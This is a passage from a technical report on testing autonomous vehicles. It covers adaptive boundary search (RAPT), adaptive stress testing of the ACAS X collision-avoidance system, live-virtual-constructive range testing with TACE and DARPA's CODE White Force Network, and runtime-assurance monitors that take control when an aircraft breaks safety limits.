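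A weakness of this formula is that the variance and the information value are both zero if all the neighbours succeeded, however far away they are. The search could therefore miss a small pocket of failure surrounded by successes unless an early run happened to land in it. For a later field test, Mullins reserved 30,000 of 150,000 runs for a general search of the whole space, which is a sensible precaution.

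After the search, RAPT sorts the results. With yes-or-no scores, each combination of answers is a performance mode. With continuous scores, such as distance or fuel, a *clustering* algorithm groups runs with similar scores, without being told the number of groups in advance. A second algorithm splits each group into patches of neighbouring conditions, because a vehicle may fail under two unrelated sets of conditions. For each run, RAPT then finds the nearest run with a different outcome, and it keeps the closest pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are nearly identical, so the differences between them are clues to why the outcomes differed.

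In one pair of simulated runs from the dissertation, the vehicle had to survey three areas, surface to transmit within a time window, and return home without crossing a forbidden zone. The runs differed slightly in the length of the window. With the shorter window, the vehicle abandoned a blocked passage sooner and saved enough fuel to finish the mission, but it then became trapped between the obstacles and the forbidden zone, and crossed the zone to get home. With the longer window, it got home safely but did not finish the mission. Few test planners would have guessed that the length of a transmission window could affect whether a vehicle entered a forbidden zone.

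To compare search methods, the team used mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew. On a two-input function, the 2017 version covered almost the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that a Latin hypercube needed. On a three-input function, Mullins needed 12,100 runs to cover 90% of the boundary with the nearest-neighbour method, 21,300 with the Gaussian process and 26,200 with a Sobol sequence. The nearest-neighbour method needed fewer than 1,000 runs with two inputs, so one extra input increased the number of runs more than tenfold. An existing sequential method did little better than even spacing, because its designers wanted an accurate model everywhere, not especially at boundaries.

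Inputs that have no effect on the result also make the search less efficient. Mullins estimated how much each input mattered and shrank the ranges of the unimportant ones. When the team added as many as ten irrelevant inputs to the three-input function, the share of runs near the boundary fell by about 15% with this correction and about 90% without it.

In the largest study, the underwater mission with 18 inputs, the team submitted a million runs for each method. The adaptive search sampled rare outcomes more often, and the share of boundary samples on all but the most common type of boundary rose by at least half. But the average distance to a boundary shrank by only about 10%. The advantage over even spacing is therefore much smaller at a realistic scale than on the simple functions. The team also deliberately gave the vehicle poor decision-making so that there would be many boundaries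 to find. Mature software that rarely fails would be a harder test of the method.

The early studies assumed that a scenario always ends the same way. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) added drifting navigation and changing currents, and ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on one run, stayed safe but missed a survey area on another, and finished the survey but crossed a forbidden zone on a third. This noise turns a sharp boundary between outcomes into a wide band. Once the band filled most of the scenario space, the adaptive search did no better than a Sobol sequence.

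The vehicle had planned much the same route in all three runs, so its decision had not changed and its navigation was at fault. Mullins and colleagues found that boundaries in continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, stayed sharp when the boundaries in yes-or-no results were no longer clear. But experts still have to choose the measurements. RAPT can find conditions that nobody thought of, but it detects only the effects it has been set up to score. If the two aircraft leave part of their area unsearched and no score records it, RAPT will miss the problem.

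### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

While RAPT changes the conditions at the start of a run, adaptive stress testing changes what happens during it. At each step, the search chooses disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft, to try to steer the system into a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that finding any failure at all is too easy a goal, because an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and no autopilot could avoid it. Engineers learn more from the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

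If the disturbances at successive steps are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose two sequences of three steps both bring the aircraft too close together. The first has two ordinary steps and one freak gust, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, so its probability is 0.00025. The second has three mildly unusual steps with probabilities of 0.1 each, so its probability is 0.001. The second is four times as likely, but a tester writing scenarios by hand would probably think of the freak gust first, because none of the events in the second sequence would attract attention alone.

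Lee and colleagues treat the search as reinforcement learning, with the search software as an opponent that earns a reward for causing trouble. The reward has three parts:

- at every step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbances;
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run that does not fail, a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

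Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences have higher totals. In the example, the total is about −8.3 for the sequence with the freak gust and −6.9 for the other. The miss distance guides the search before it has found a failure. If the separation limit is 100 metres, a run with a closest pass of 130 metres loses 30 points and one with a closest pass of 300 metres loses 200, so the search builds on the first. The designer makes the gap between bonus and penalty large enough that finding a failure always takes priority. Once the search has found one, it looks only for likelier failures.

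The team applied the method to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid an approaching aircraft. They had prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, but only as compiled programs that kept their internal state hidden. The search therefore could not set the disturbances directly. It chose *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same "random" disturbances, so a list of seeds is enough to replay an entire encounter. The search builds a tree of these lists:

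1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, it either tries a new seed or follows one it has used before. It prefers seeds with a high average reward, plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
3. It uses the total reward to update the average for every seed on the path, and saves the path if it is the best so far.

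When the search has visited a point *N* times and used one of its seeds *n* times, the score for that seed is

average reward + c √(ln N / n)

where the constant *c* controls how much the search explores. There are so many possible seeds that the search might never use one twice, so a separate rule allows new ones only gradually as the number of visits grows.

Lee and colleagues searched encounters involving two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines these as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who used them to improve the system and assess its risks. They also ran ACAS X beside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the search only for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A test team could run the same comparison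 between old and new software whenever a developer delivers an update, since a change to the route planner might fix one fault and introduce another.

The prototypes were unfinished, but their developers were trying to prevent collisions, so finding failures in them from outside is stronger evidence for the method than finding failures in a deliberately weak vehicle would be. The method searches for failures, so finding none does not prove there are none, and it does not estimate the overall probability of an accident. Because it concentrates on making one failure more likely, it may also miss a different, rarer fault unless the team starts a new search for it.

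The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities. Engineers have long records of wind and can measure sensor noise, but they would have to guess how often a driver who hears an aircraft turns off the road. If the guess is too low, the search will favour failures that involve the weather over those that involve the driver. This matters most in interactive environments, where other people's responses are the hardest thing to model.

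Interest in the method has spread beyond aviation. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for spacecraft that adapt to what they find, recommends it for discovering rare and dangerous conditions, and reports that NASA centres including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory are exploring related methods. It argues that for such spacecraft, showing that the whole system behaves correctly matters more than checking requirements written beforehand. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same formulation for ship systems whose inner workings assessors cannot see. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) states that the most valuable data come from tests near a system's operating limits. RAPT is based on the same reasoning.

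### Large batches and a few accurate tests

No single method is both broad and accurate. A simulator can run many scenarios only because it simplifies the world, and realistic flights are too slow and expensive to cover many. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between broad and accurate tests. The team starts with one component, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its images, and runs a large batch of simplified simulations. It discards the conditions where the component is certain to fail or succeed easily, and tests a few of the remaining ones more accurately. If the results agree with the simulations, the team adds more components or a wider range of conditions and repeats the cycle, until it is testing the whole system in realistic missions.

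The department says that when the results disagree, the usual cause is a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the large batch. The team has to find the flaw, fix it and run the batch again. Correcting only the prediction that proved wrong is not enough, because every other result in the batch, including those that looked safe, depended on the same model.

The department also advises comparing the spread of the results, because agreement on the average is not enough. Suppose the simulator predicts that the two aircraft will pass 140 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the flights give the same average with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The limit of 100 metres is four standard deviations below the average in simulation but only 1.3 below it in flight, so the simulator would predict almost no breaches, but the aircraft would break the limit fairly often.

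Mullins describes a trial of this approach at the Navy's undersea test range at Keyport in November 2017. RAPT generated 150,000 scenarios, of which about 123,000 ran successfully. The team had time for only 24 runs in the water, and chose five pairs of scenarios, each with one scenario on either side of a boundary. Before going to sea, they simulated 2,000 slight variations of each scenario. Most of the chosen scenarios turned out to be much closer to a boundary than the first search had suggested, and some were near other boundaries it had missed.

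In the water, the team found that the simulator's tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and that the vehicle's speed did not match the simulation either. The first pair of scenarios behaved as predicted, and so did the last, though bad weather allowed only one run of each scenario. In two other pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary, and the team had to adjust the time window or the starting battery level before the vehicle's decision changed.

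Mullins counted the trial a success because the vehicle showed every behaviour the team had set out to test. That is fair, but the simulator predicted the vehicle's decisions better than their timing. Predicting the decisions may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but a range officer setting a safe battery level needs to know the timing. Adjusting the scenarios by hand saved the day's testing but did not correct the 123,000 runs that had used the wrong tides.

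### What a simulator leaves out

The Department of Defense writes that simulation running faster than real time can examine an autonomous system "over trillions of scenarios". Whether this is realistic depends on how long each scenario lasts. If a route planner takes a thousandth of a second to make one decision, 1,000 computers could test a trillion decisions in 12 days. A trillion missions of 20 minutes each would add up to 38 million years of flight. Even at 1,000 times real speed, simulating them would take 38,000 computers a full year. The million-run studies of the underwater vehicle are a better guide to what a test team can do with whole missions.

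Some software cannot run faster than real time. The department acknowledges that developers may have designed the decision-making to work only in real time, and that speeding it up can make the results less realistic. Mullins tried training a neural network to imitate a vehicle's software and run in its place. This speeds up the search, but the team then has to check any boundary it finds against the original software.

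A more serious objection is that a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. The guidebook lists unrealistic assumptions, scarce data and overreliance among simulation's limitations, and that list is a better guide than its claim elsewhere that simulation can address "all operational conditions and edge cases". At Keyport, the simulator included tides, and the error became obvious when the vehicle's tracks did not match. An omission is much harder to notice. If the simulated driver follows a fixed loop, none of the 1.1 trillion combinations includes a driver who hears the aircraft and hides in a wood. RAPT cannot find a boundary in a condition it does not vary, and adaptive stress testing cannot choose a disturbance the simulator lacks. The company ispace lost its first lunar lander in 2023 after many simulated landings that had not properly represented the terrain on its route.

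To reduce the problem, the Department of Defense recommends that testers run the vehicle's actual software inside the simulator, update the models with data from real tests, and use a government-owned simulator so that the developer's assumptions are challenged. Testers can also use hazard analysis to identify possible missing factors before running the first batch.

The batch-and-verify cycle can miss some simulator errors because the team uses the simulator to help choose the flights. If the simulator wrongly shows that a condition is safe and uninteresting, the team will not fly it, and every round of checking will miss the error. A team can guard against this by reserving some flights for conditions chosen without the simulator. Experienced operators could choose these conditions, or the team could instruct the target vehicle's driver to try to get away.

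## Building a reactive environment on a live range

A driver trying to escape is a good opponent for two small aircraft, but a test range can supply only a few real opponents and should not endanger people for the sake of realism. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017), in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, argue that a full test of an autonomous system may need hundreds or even thousands of other decision-makers. They also question whether a team testing an aircraft's ability to avoid a hang glider should use one with a college student in it.

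Test teams mix real and simulated vehicles in *live, virtual and constructive* (LVC) testing. Live vehicles are real, virtual vehicles are simulations that people operate, and constructive vehicles are simulations that software operates. A real aircraft flies over an empty range while its software receives information about simulated vehicles, which respond to what the aircraft does.

A real camera cannot detect a simulated truck. Scheidt and colleagues describe two common workarounds. A team can replace the aircraft's sensor with a simulated one, but then the aircraft has trouble detecting real vehicles. The team can also simulate the entire aircraft, which works well in early development but not for final checks on the real machine. A better approach is to keep the aircraft's sensors and add simulated detections to their data before it reaches the autonomy software. TACE, the test system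 from Johns Hopkins APL, works roughly this way.

### From a simulated truck to a real turn

TACE consists of a ground station, a small package of software on the aircraft and a radio link between them. The onboard software sits between the autonomy's computer and the autopilot, so it can change the information that reaches the autonomy and intercept the commands that come back. In the design that Scheidt and colleagues published in 2015, a simulated truck affects a real aircraft in six steps:

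1. On the ground, a program called the *synthetic-forces generator* moves the truck. It tracks every simulated actor and keeps a copy of each real vehicle, which it updates from radioed position reports.
2. A simple sensor model on the ground discards everything that the aircraft could not possibly detect.
3. A wireless gateway sends the remaining information to the aircraft.
4. A detailed sensor model on the aircraft works out whether its sensor would detect the truck at that moment. If so, it passes a detection to the autonomy.
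5. The autonomy chooses what to do. Its commands pass an onboard safety monitor on the way to the autopilot, and the aircraft turns.
6. The generator moves its copy of the aircraft to match. The truck's simulated driver may now notice the aircraft and leave the road, which changes what the generator does next.

The team split the sensor simulation between the ground and the aircraft because neither side could run all of it. The ground computers can simulate hundreds of actors, but they receive the aircraft's attitude by radio, after a delay. The delay matters because when a small aircraft flying at 150 metres rolls 20 degrees, the centre of its camera's view moves by about 55 metres. The onboard computer gets the attitude immediately but has little spare processing power. The ground filter has to keep any actor that might be in view, because the detailed model can reject a truck that is out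 of view but cannot restore one that the filter has removed.

Equipment on American ranges often communicates through standard software called TENA, which engineers seldom use over radio, so the TACE team wrote its own gateway. Its three queues send safety messages first, then sensor data and position reports, and finally reports on the gateway itself. An emergency stop therefore waits for at most one message already being sent.

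Scheidt and colleagues give two accounts of what happens to less urgent messages when the link is poor. They first describe queues that store messages and guarantee delivery, but in their conclusion they describe a link that drops low-priority data so that urgent data arrives on time. The difference is important for a test because a stored report of the truck's position may arrive after the truck has moved on, whereas a dropped report leaves a gap until the next one arrives.

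D'Amico later told Barton that tests of autonomous teams may need four separate radio networks. The team's own network should have realistic interference, while a second, near-perfect network records what information each vehicle had and when. The other two carry ordinary flight data and safety commands. If everything shared one channel, data about simulated trucks could delay the aircraft's messages to each other, and testers might blame the autonomy.

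### What a simulated driver knows

The generator holds the exact position of every vehicle, but a simulated driver with access to all of this would be an unfair opponent. TACE therefore gives each simulated actor four parts:

- a *sensor model*, which determines what the actor could observe from where it is;
- a *communications model*, which determines which messages from others reach it, and when;
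- a *world model*, which stores what the actor currently believes;
- a *cognitive model*, which uses those beliefs to decide what to do.

Suppose the driver has a lookout on a hill two kilometres away. The lookout's sensor model calculates that the aircraft is visible, the sighting goes into the lookout's world model, and the cognitive model generates a warning to the driver. The communications model then determines whether the warning gets through. If it does, the driver's world model includes an aircraft to the north, and the driver may turn into a wood. If high ground blocks the radio, the driver stays on the road.

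A person can replace the cognitive model. TACE shows the actor's beliefs on a screen, and the person decides what to do, which turns a constructive actor into a virtual one. The person has the same limited information as the software, so a team can compare the two fairly.

The actors in the early tests could search, patrol, pursue, and avoid threats and collisions, but they did not plan ahead. A driver could flee from an aircraft, for example, but would not wait in hiding for the aircraft's battery to run low. The actors also kept each belief until a newer report replaced it, without estimating how things might have changed in between. A driver who last saw the aircraft in the north would keep acting as if it were still there. TACE accepts other decision software, so better opponents are possible, but developers would have to build them.

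### Flights at Aberdeen

The team first flew TACE at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. In phase 1, the system under test was a Procerus Unicorn, a small uncrewed aircraft. It had to keep away from a real radio-controlled rotorcraft and a real ground vehicle. In phase 2, a small fixed-wing aircraft replaced the rotorcraft.

The vignettes pushed the autonomy towards breaking range rules to test whether the safety monitor would step in. The rules tested covered forbidden areas, minimum distances from other real vehicles and the steepest permitted bank. The team also checked that people on the ground could take control at any time. In one vignette, the Unicorn moved away from real vehicles while interacting with a simulated one. Phase 2 added more capable simulated actors. According to Lutz and colleagues, it also included three-dimensional no-fly zones and missions in which the aircraft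 cooperated with both real and simulated partners.

Scheidt and colleagues concluded that the onboard equipment could prevent unsafe actions and that the simulated data "accurately stimulates" the autonomy's decisions. In their laboratory tests with the real hardware, safety messages arrived on time over a poor link and the simulated actors stayed synchronised. But their paper does not give the number of flights, the measured delay or the position error. The detailed results of phase 1 went into a separate laboratory report. The claim of accuracy is particularly hard to assess because the paper does not compare an encounter with a simulated vehicle to the same encounter with a real one.

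The Navy's Atlantic Test Range was the first to adopt TACE. Its staff needed to keep uncrewed aircraft inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace, so they used only the boundary warnings, on a ground computer, and not the simulated world.

### Ten vignettes at Edwards

Lutz and colleagues report fuller use of the system at Edwards Air Force Base, where the team ran ten vignettes with the Lynx, a hand-launched aircraft that weighs 6.6 pounds empty. The team reused many of the Aberdeen vignettes and made each one harder than the last. The vignettes covered lost radio links, aircraft limits such as bank angle, range boundaries and aircraft that came too close together.

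The mission with two aircraft and a target was one of the ten. An Air Force simulation program on the ground, called AFSIM, moved the target vehicle, which existed only as data. Each Lynx had a low-resolution camera, but it was there to give the pilot a view.

One aircraft reported a simulated vehicle, and the other flew over and broke the separation rule, so the safety monitor ended the run. Although the vehicle was simulated, the response to it put the two aircraft at risk of colliding.

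This flight was meant to demonstrate the test equipment, and it did that well. It is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because the decision-making software was a stand-in called the Autonomy Tool Kit and the simulated vehicle did not respond to the aircraft. Lutz and colleagues also give no separation distance, response time or number of repeat flights. D'Amico told Barton that a test engineer would want to restart the sequence to see whether the same behaviour recurred. The engineer would also ask whether the algorithm had failed, whether the aircraft's picture of the world was accurate and whether the override had worked. The published accounts do not include the answers for this flight.

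The dates are also unclear. Lutz and colleagues describe the ten vignettes as complete in a 2018 conference paper, but Thuloweit (2019), in the base's news article *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, dates the test unit's "first autonomy flight test" to 26–28 February 2019. Johns Hopkins may have run the earlier flights before the base's own unit took over, but neither Lutz and colleagues nor Thuloweit says so. In the February test, according to Thuloweit, a Lynx turned back from a virtual border and tracked a simulated ground vehicle without human commands. Casem reports in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* that the unit then moved on to a 12-foot jet capable of about 250 knots, which it flew on 25 July to test the safety monitor.

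### Taking away radio and navigation

The White Force Network extends TACE for CODE, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up to develop aircraft that can cooperate while an enemy jams their radios and satellite navigation. Testers could not safely jam the GPS signal of an aircraft in flight, so the network creates the effects of jamming in software. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* describes a workstation with switches that let the test director turn these effects on.

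Radio jamming is the simpler case. The ground software places a simulated jammer on the range and calculates its reach from its power and its position relative to the aircraft. When a real aircraft comes within reach, the onboard software intercepts messages before the autonomy can read them. The aircraft can regain contact by flying out of the jammer's reach, as it might in a real mission.

To simulate GPS jamming, the network adds a growing error to the position that the autonomy receives, imitating the drift of a navigation system without satellites. The autopilot keeps the true position so that the aircraft remains safe, but the autonomy's commands can then send the aircraft to the wrong place. Suppose the autonomy's reported position is 80 metres too far east, and it calculates this error, perhaps with help from another aircraft. To reach a target 500 metres east, it correctly commands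 580 metres in its shifted coordinates. The autopilot, using the true position, would overshoot by 80 metres.

The network therefore subtracts the false 80 metres from each command before the autopilot receives it. If the autonomy software has detected the error and compensated for it, the aircraft reaches the target. If the software has not detected the error, it commands 500 metres and the subtraction sends the aircraft to 420, where a jammed aircraft would have ended up. Without the subtraction, the aircraft would reach the target only if the software failed to detect the jamming.

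Scheidt and colleagues planned to add simulated targets in the next phase. The network would insert them after the aircraft's recognition software had turned raw images into a list of targets, so no one would have to draw a convincing truck into live video. It could also delete real targets from that list. If a simulated missile destroys a real truck, the truck is still on the range, so the software has to remove it from every later detection.

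The team required more than 50 updates a second because an aircraft working from old data may respond to a situation that has already changed for everyone else, which can invalidate the test. The team also chose a radio protocol that drops late messages rather than delaying newer ones. This choice settles, at least for this system, the question that the two accounts of TACE's queues left open.

In April and May 2017, two competing contractors tested their CODE software at China Lake in California on the RQ-23 TigerShark, a much larger aircraft than the Lynx. Simulated TigerSharks running the same software could join the real ones. The ground equipment recorded the position of every CODE aircraft relative to each jammer, so analysts could check that jamming had started and stopped where it should. Scheidt and colleagues report that the network met all its requirements, but they do not publish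 success rates or say how the two contractors compared. One of the team's most persistent problems was keeping firewalls and network ports consistent while operating systems and computer settings kept changing.

### Testing one service at a time

Installing an LVC system takes a lot of work, which a test unit would rather not repeat for every new algorithm. Eaton, Chong and Maciejewski (2018), in *Services-Based Testing of Autonomy (SBTA)*, proposed keeping a small fleet of cheap aircraft with the same safety monitor, LVC equipment and software connections. Developers would plug in a *service*, such as a tracking algorithm or a new sensor. The connections would come from UxAS, an Air Force system in which separate programs exchange messages in a fixed format.

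The team first measures how the bare aircraft flies, then installs the common software and checks that the aircraft still works. Next, the team adds the new service and confirms that the service receives messages correctly. It tests performance last, so if the service fails then, the team has already ruled out many other causes.

The fleet would have several sizes of aircraft. The Lynx can carry only 1.6 pounds, so most of its sensing has to be simulated. A tracking algorithm could first fly on the Lynx, following a simulated truck, while engineers finished the real sensor. The algorithm and sensor would then fly together on a larger aircraft such as the Arcturus T-20, which can carry 75 pounds, and later on another aircraft to check that they still worked. Eaton and colleagues expected that any concerns remaining when the service reached its final vehicle would be specific to that vehicle.

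That is probably too optimistic. A Lynx cruises at about 16 metres a second and takes about a minute to reach a target one kilometre away, while a jet at 250 knots takes eight seconds. A planner that needs three seconds to choose a route may work well on the Lynx and be useless on the jet. The Department of Defense also recommends such *surrogate platforms* (well-understood vehicles that carry the autonomy in place of the final one), but it warns that results may not transfer if the surrogate differs too much from the intended vehicle.

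### TACE after Edwards

In 2023, Johns Hopkins APL announced that TACE would provide safety monitoring and LVC environments for Autonomy Prime, an Air Force programme that lets companies try out autonomy software cheaply. Flights began on 20 July at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with the Osprey MK III, a small uncrewed aircraft. King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* reports five flights over three days, totalling 2.7 hours. The team programmed the autonomy to leave the permitted airspace, and each time the monitor sent the aircraft to a safe point. King says TACE can also change the autonomy's view of the world, but these flights tested the monitor.

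*Autonomy Proving Ground Advances With First Alternative Navigation Flight* (King, 2025) reports that the Osprey flew again in August 2025, testing navigation without GPS and carrying an outside developer's software for the first time. The article does not mention TACE, so it does not show whether the system was still in use. An undated Johns Hopkins APL project page, *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime*, says the laboratory will extend its LVC environments to new missions and vehicles.

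The general method has remained in use. On 11 December 2025, the Navy flew two uncrewed jets off California under the direction of a virtual fighter, and the jets defended patrol areas against two simulated aircraft (NAVAIR, *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, 2026). In summer 2026, Airbus added virtual allies and threats to a German Air Force exercise with real jets (Airbus, 2026). Neither account mentions TACE.

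### How a false world shows in the data

The Department of Defense recommends live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing for 11 of the 13 specific challenges in its guidebook. It warns that accurate simulations are difficult to build, that connecting them to real equipment takes specialists and that the tools are expensive. A test team also has to recognise when the simulation has invalidated a particular test flight.

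Testers can easily overlook simulated actors that behave too simply, because the autonomy tends to do well against them. The best way to catch them is to compare the actors' tracks across runs. If the aircraft approaches from the north on one run and the south on the next, and the truck drives the same way both times, the truck is not reacting. The Edwards vehicle would fail this check. A truck that does react may still be predictable, so the team can let a person drive it for some runs. If the aircraft keeps the truck in view on nine runs out of ten with the simulated driver but loses it on half the runs with a human driver, the first result is due more to the simulated driver's predictability than to the aircraft's ability.

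Delay produces a more regular pattern of errors. If position reports reach the aircraft two seconds late, a truck moving at 5 metres a second will appear 10 metres behind its true position, and an aircraft moving at 100 metres a second will appear 200 metres behind. Unlike random sensor noise, the error always points backwards along the target's path and grows with the target's speed. The team can measure the delay directly by time-stamping each message when it leaves the generator and when it reaches the autonomy, provided that both computers share an accurate clock. It should measure each aircraft separately, because two aircraft with different delays will place the truck in different positions, and the team may mistake the resulting failure to cooperate for a flaw in how the autonomy coordinates them.

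Simulated detections that bypass the real sensor are often unrealistically clean. A simulated truck may appear at almost the same distance on every pass, without the brief dropouts or false detections, such as a shed mistaken for a truck, that occur when a real camera is affected by glare, shadow and vibration. To measure the difference, a team can park a real truck on the range, record when the aircraft's own camera and software detect it, and then fly the same passes with a simulated truck in the same place. If the real detections range from 150 to 400 metres and the simulated ones are all close to 400, the autonomy has been getting more warning in simulation than it would in service. If the aircraft has no suitable camera, as with the Lynx, the test can show how the autonomy responds to a detection but not whether the aircraft would have detected the truck.

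The real and simulated worlds can also contradict each other. A simulated truck may drive through a real building, or the aircraft may keep detecting it through a real hill that is missing from the terrain model. Analysts can find these errors by plotting the simulated tracks and lines of sight on an accurate map of the range. In a GPS-jamming test, they can compare the autonomy's planned destination with the place the aircraft reached, after allowing for the injected error. A constant gap equal to that error suggests that the correction to the autopilot's commands has failed. Keeping a "destroyed" truck out of the test is harder. The White Force Network deletes the truck by its identification number, so if the recognition software loses the truck and later gives it a new number, it will reappear as a target. The log would show a new target at the exact spot where the old one was destroyed,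 and it would be reasonable for the aircraft to turn back and investigate.

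## Keeping a live test safe when the system surprises its testers

An aircraft that turns back to investigate a truck may turn towards the edge of the range or into the path of another aircraft. Testers can guard against this with a *runtime monitor*, a separate and simpler component that checks the autonomy's behaviour during the flight and takes control if the autonomy breaks a stated limit. Engineers also call the monitor a watchdog, and the general approach *runtime assurance*. The traditional response is to end the test when a vehicle leaves its planned path, but this is a poor way to test autonomy, because the testers want to see the aircraft choose paths they did not expect.

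### How the TACE Watchdog takes over

TACE has a monitor called the Watchdog. According to Lutz and colleagues and Scheidt and colleagues, it works in five steps:

1. It reads flight data from the aircraft and receives the positions of other vehicles by radio from the ground station.
2. It compares these with a list of limits. The test director writes the list before the flight, with a response for each limit. The director or the range safety officer can add or change limits during the test, for example to close part of the range.
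3. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog overrides the autonomy and commands the autopilot directly. The team nicknamed this function the "Al Haig button", after the US secretary of state who announced that he was in charge when President Reagan was shot in 1981.
4. It carries out the response for that limit, such as flying to a holding point and circling there.
5. The test director examines the situation and decides what happens next. The autonomy may resume, repeat the vignette with a different route for the simulated vehicle, or move on to another vignette.

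The vignettes at Edwards tested boundary limits, proximity limits, platform limits such as bank angle, and the loss of the radio link to the ground.

When the link is lost, the Watchdog has to respond on board, because no command from the ground can reach the aircraft. It can still compare the aircraft's position with a stored boundary, but the proximity limit is weaker because it no longer receives other aircraft's positions. Sending each aircraft to its own holding point, as the team did after the near pass at Edwards, does not depend on up-to-date positions, provided the routes to the two points do not cross.

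The responses run on a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and has a rule for every permitted move between them. For the Edwards mission, the states might be "autonomy in control", "flying to the holding point", "circling" and "pilot in control". A broken limit moves the program from "autonomy in control" to "flying to the holding point", and only the test director can move it back to "autonomy in control". TACE uses a state machine called Executable Specifications, which engineers originally developed for NASA spacecraft. Spacecraft need such software because a fault can destroy them before a controller on Earth hears about it.

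At Edwards, the Watchdog and the autonomy ran on separate small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers. On a shared computer, faulty autonomy software could use up the memory or cause a crash, stopping the Watchdog just when the aircraft needed it. Separate computers do not protect against faults in equipment that both rely on, such as the autopilot or a satellite-navigation receiver. TACE therefore also requires that a pilot on the ground be able to fly the aircraft directly through a separate control link.

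### When it is safe to switch

Engineers used the same idea in airliners before they applied it to autonomy. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one, derived from the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the flight limits of the earlier design. The *Simplex architecture*, a general version of this arrangement, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple verified one, and a decision module switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier.

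Designing the switching rule is the main difficulty, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). A rule that waits until the vehicle reaches a limit will usually act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why by distinguishing two sets of conditions. The *constraint set* contains every condition in which the vehicle is currently within its limits. The smaller *safe set* contains only those from which the vehicle can stay within them. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set, because it has not hit anything, but not in the safe set.

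Switching is therefore safe only if, at the moment of takeover, the vehicle still has a fallback that will keep it within every limit from then on. A car can meet this condition by stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must lead to a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling in clear air, and then to a landing before the fuel or battery runs out.

The safety limits must also allow for the monitor's timing. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the safe region by the furthest the vehicle could move between two checks. If a monitor checks ten times a second, an aircraft flying at 20 metres a second needs an extra 2 metres. Lutz and colleagues describe the Watchdog as acting when it detects a violation, so the test director has to set each limit well inside the point where harm would occur.

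Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor *unlatched* if it returns control to the autonomy as soon as the vehicle is safe again. Near a boundary, control can then switch rapidly back and forth as the autonomy steers out and the monitor steers back in. A *latched* monitor keeps control until some further condition is met. TACE's monitor is latched because it waits for the test director before returning control.

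The best-known monitoring system in service, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, monitors a human pilot's flying. It predicts whether its recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, would still clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

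The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A test of autonomy has no pilot who might do this, but an unnecessary takeover still ends the run before the testers have learned what they set out to learn.

### How much room a turn needs

The size of the margin at a range boundary depends mainly on how tightly the aircraft can turn. In a level turn, the radius is

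r = v² / (g tan φ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *φ* is the bank angle. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary gets closer until it has turned through 90 degrees, which takes it one turn radius nearer. The margin also has to include the distance flown before the turn begins and the possible error in the aircraft's position.

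| | Small aircraft | Fast jet |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s | 200 m/s |
| Bank angle | 30° | 60° |
| Turn radius | 71 m | 2,354 m |
| Distance flown in a 0.5-second delay | 10 m | 100 m |
| Position error | 5 m | 5 m |
| Total margin | about 86 m | about 2.5 km |

At the same bank angle, an aircraft flying ten times as fast would have a turning radius 100 times as large. The jet banks more steeply, so its radius is only about 33 times as large. On a range 10 kilometres wide, a 2.5-kilometre margin on each side would leave the jet half the width.

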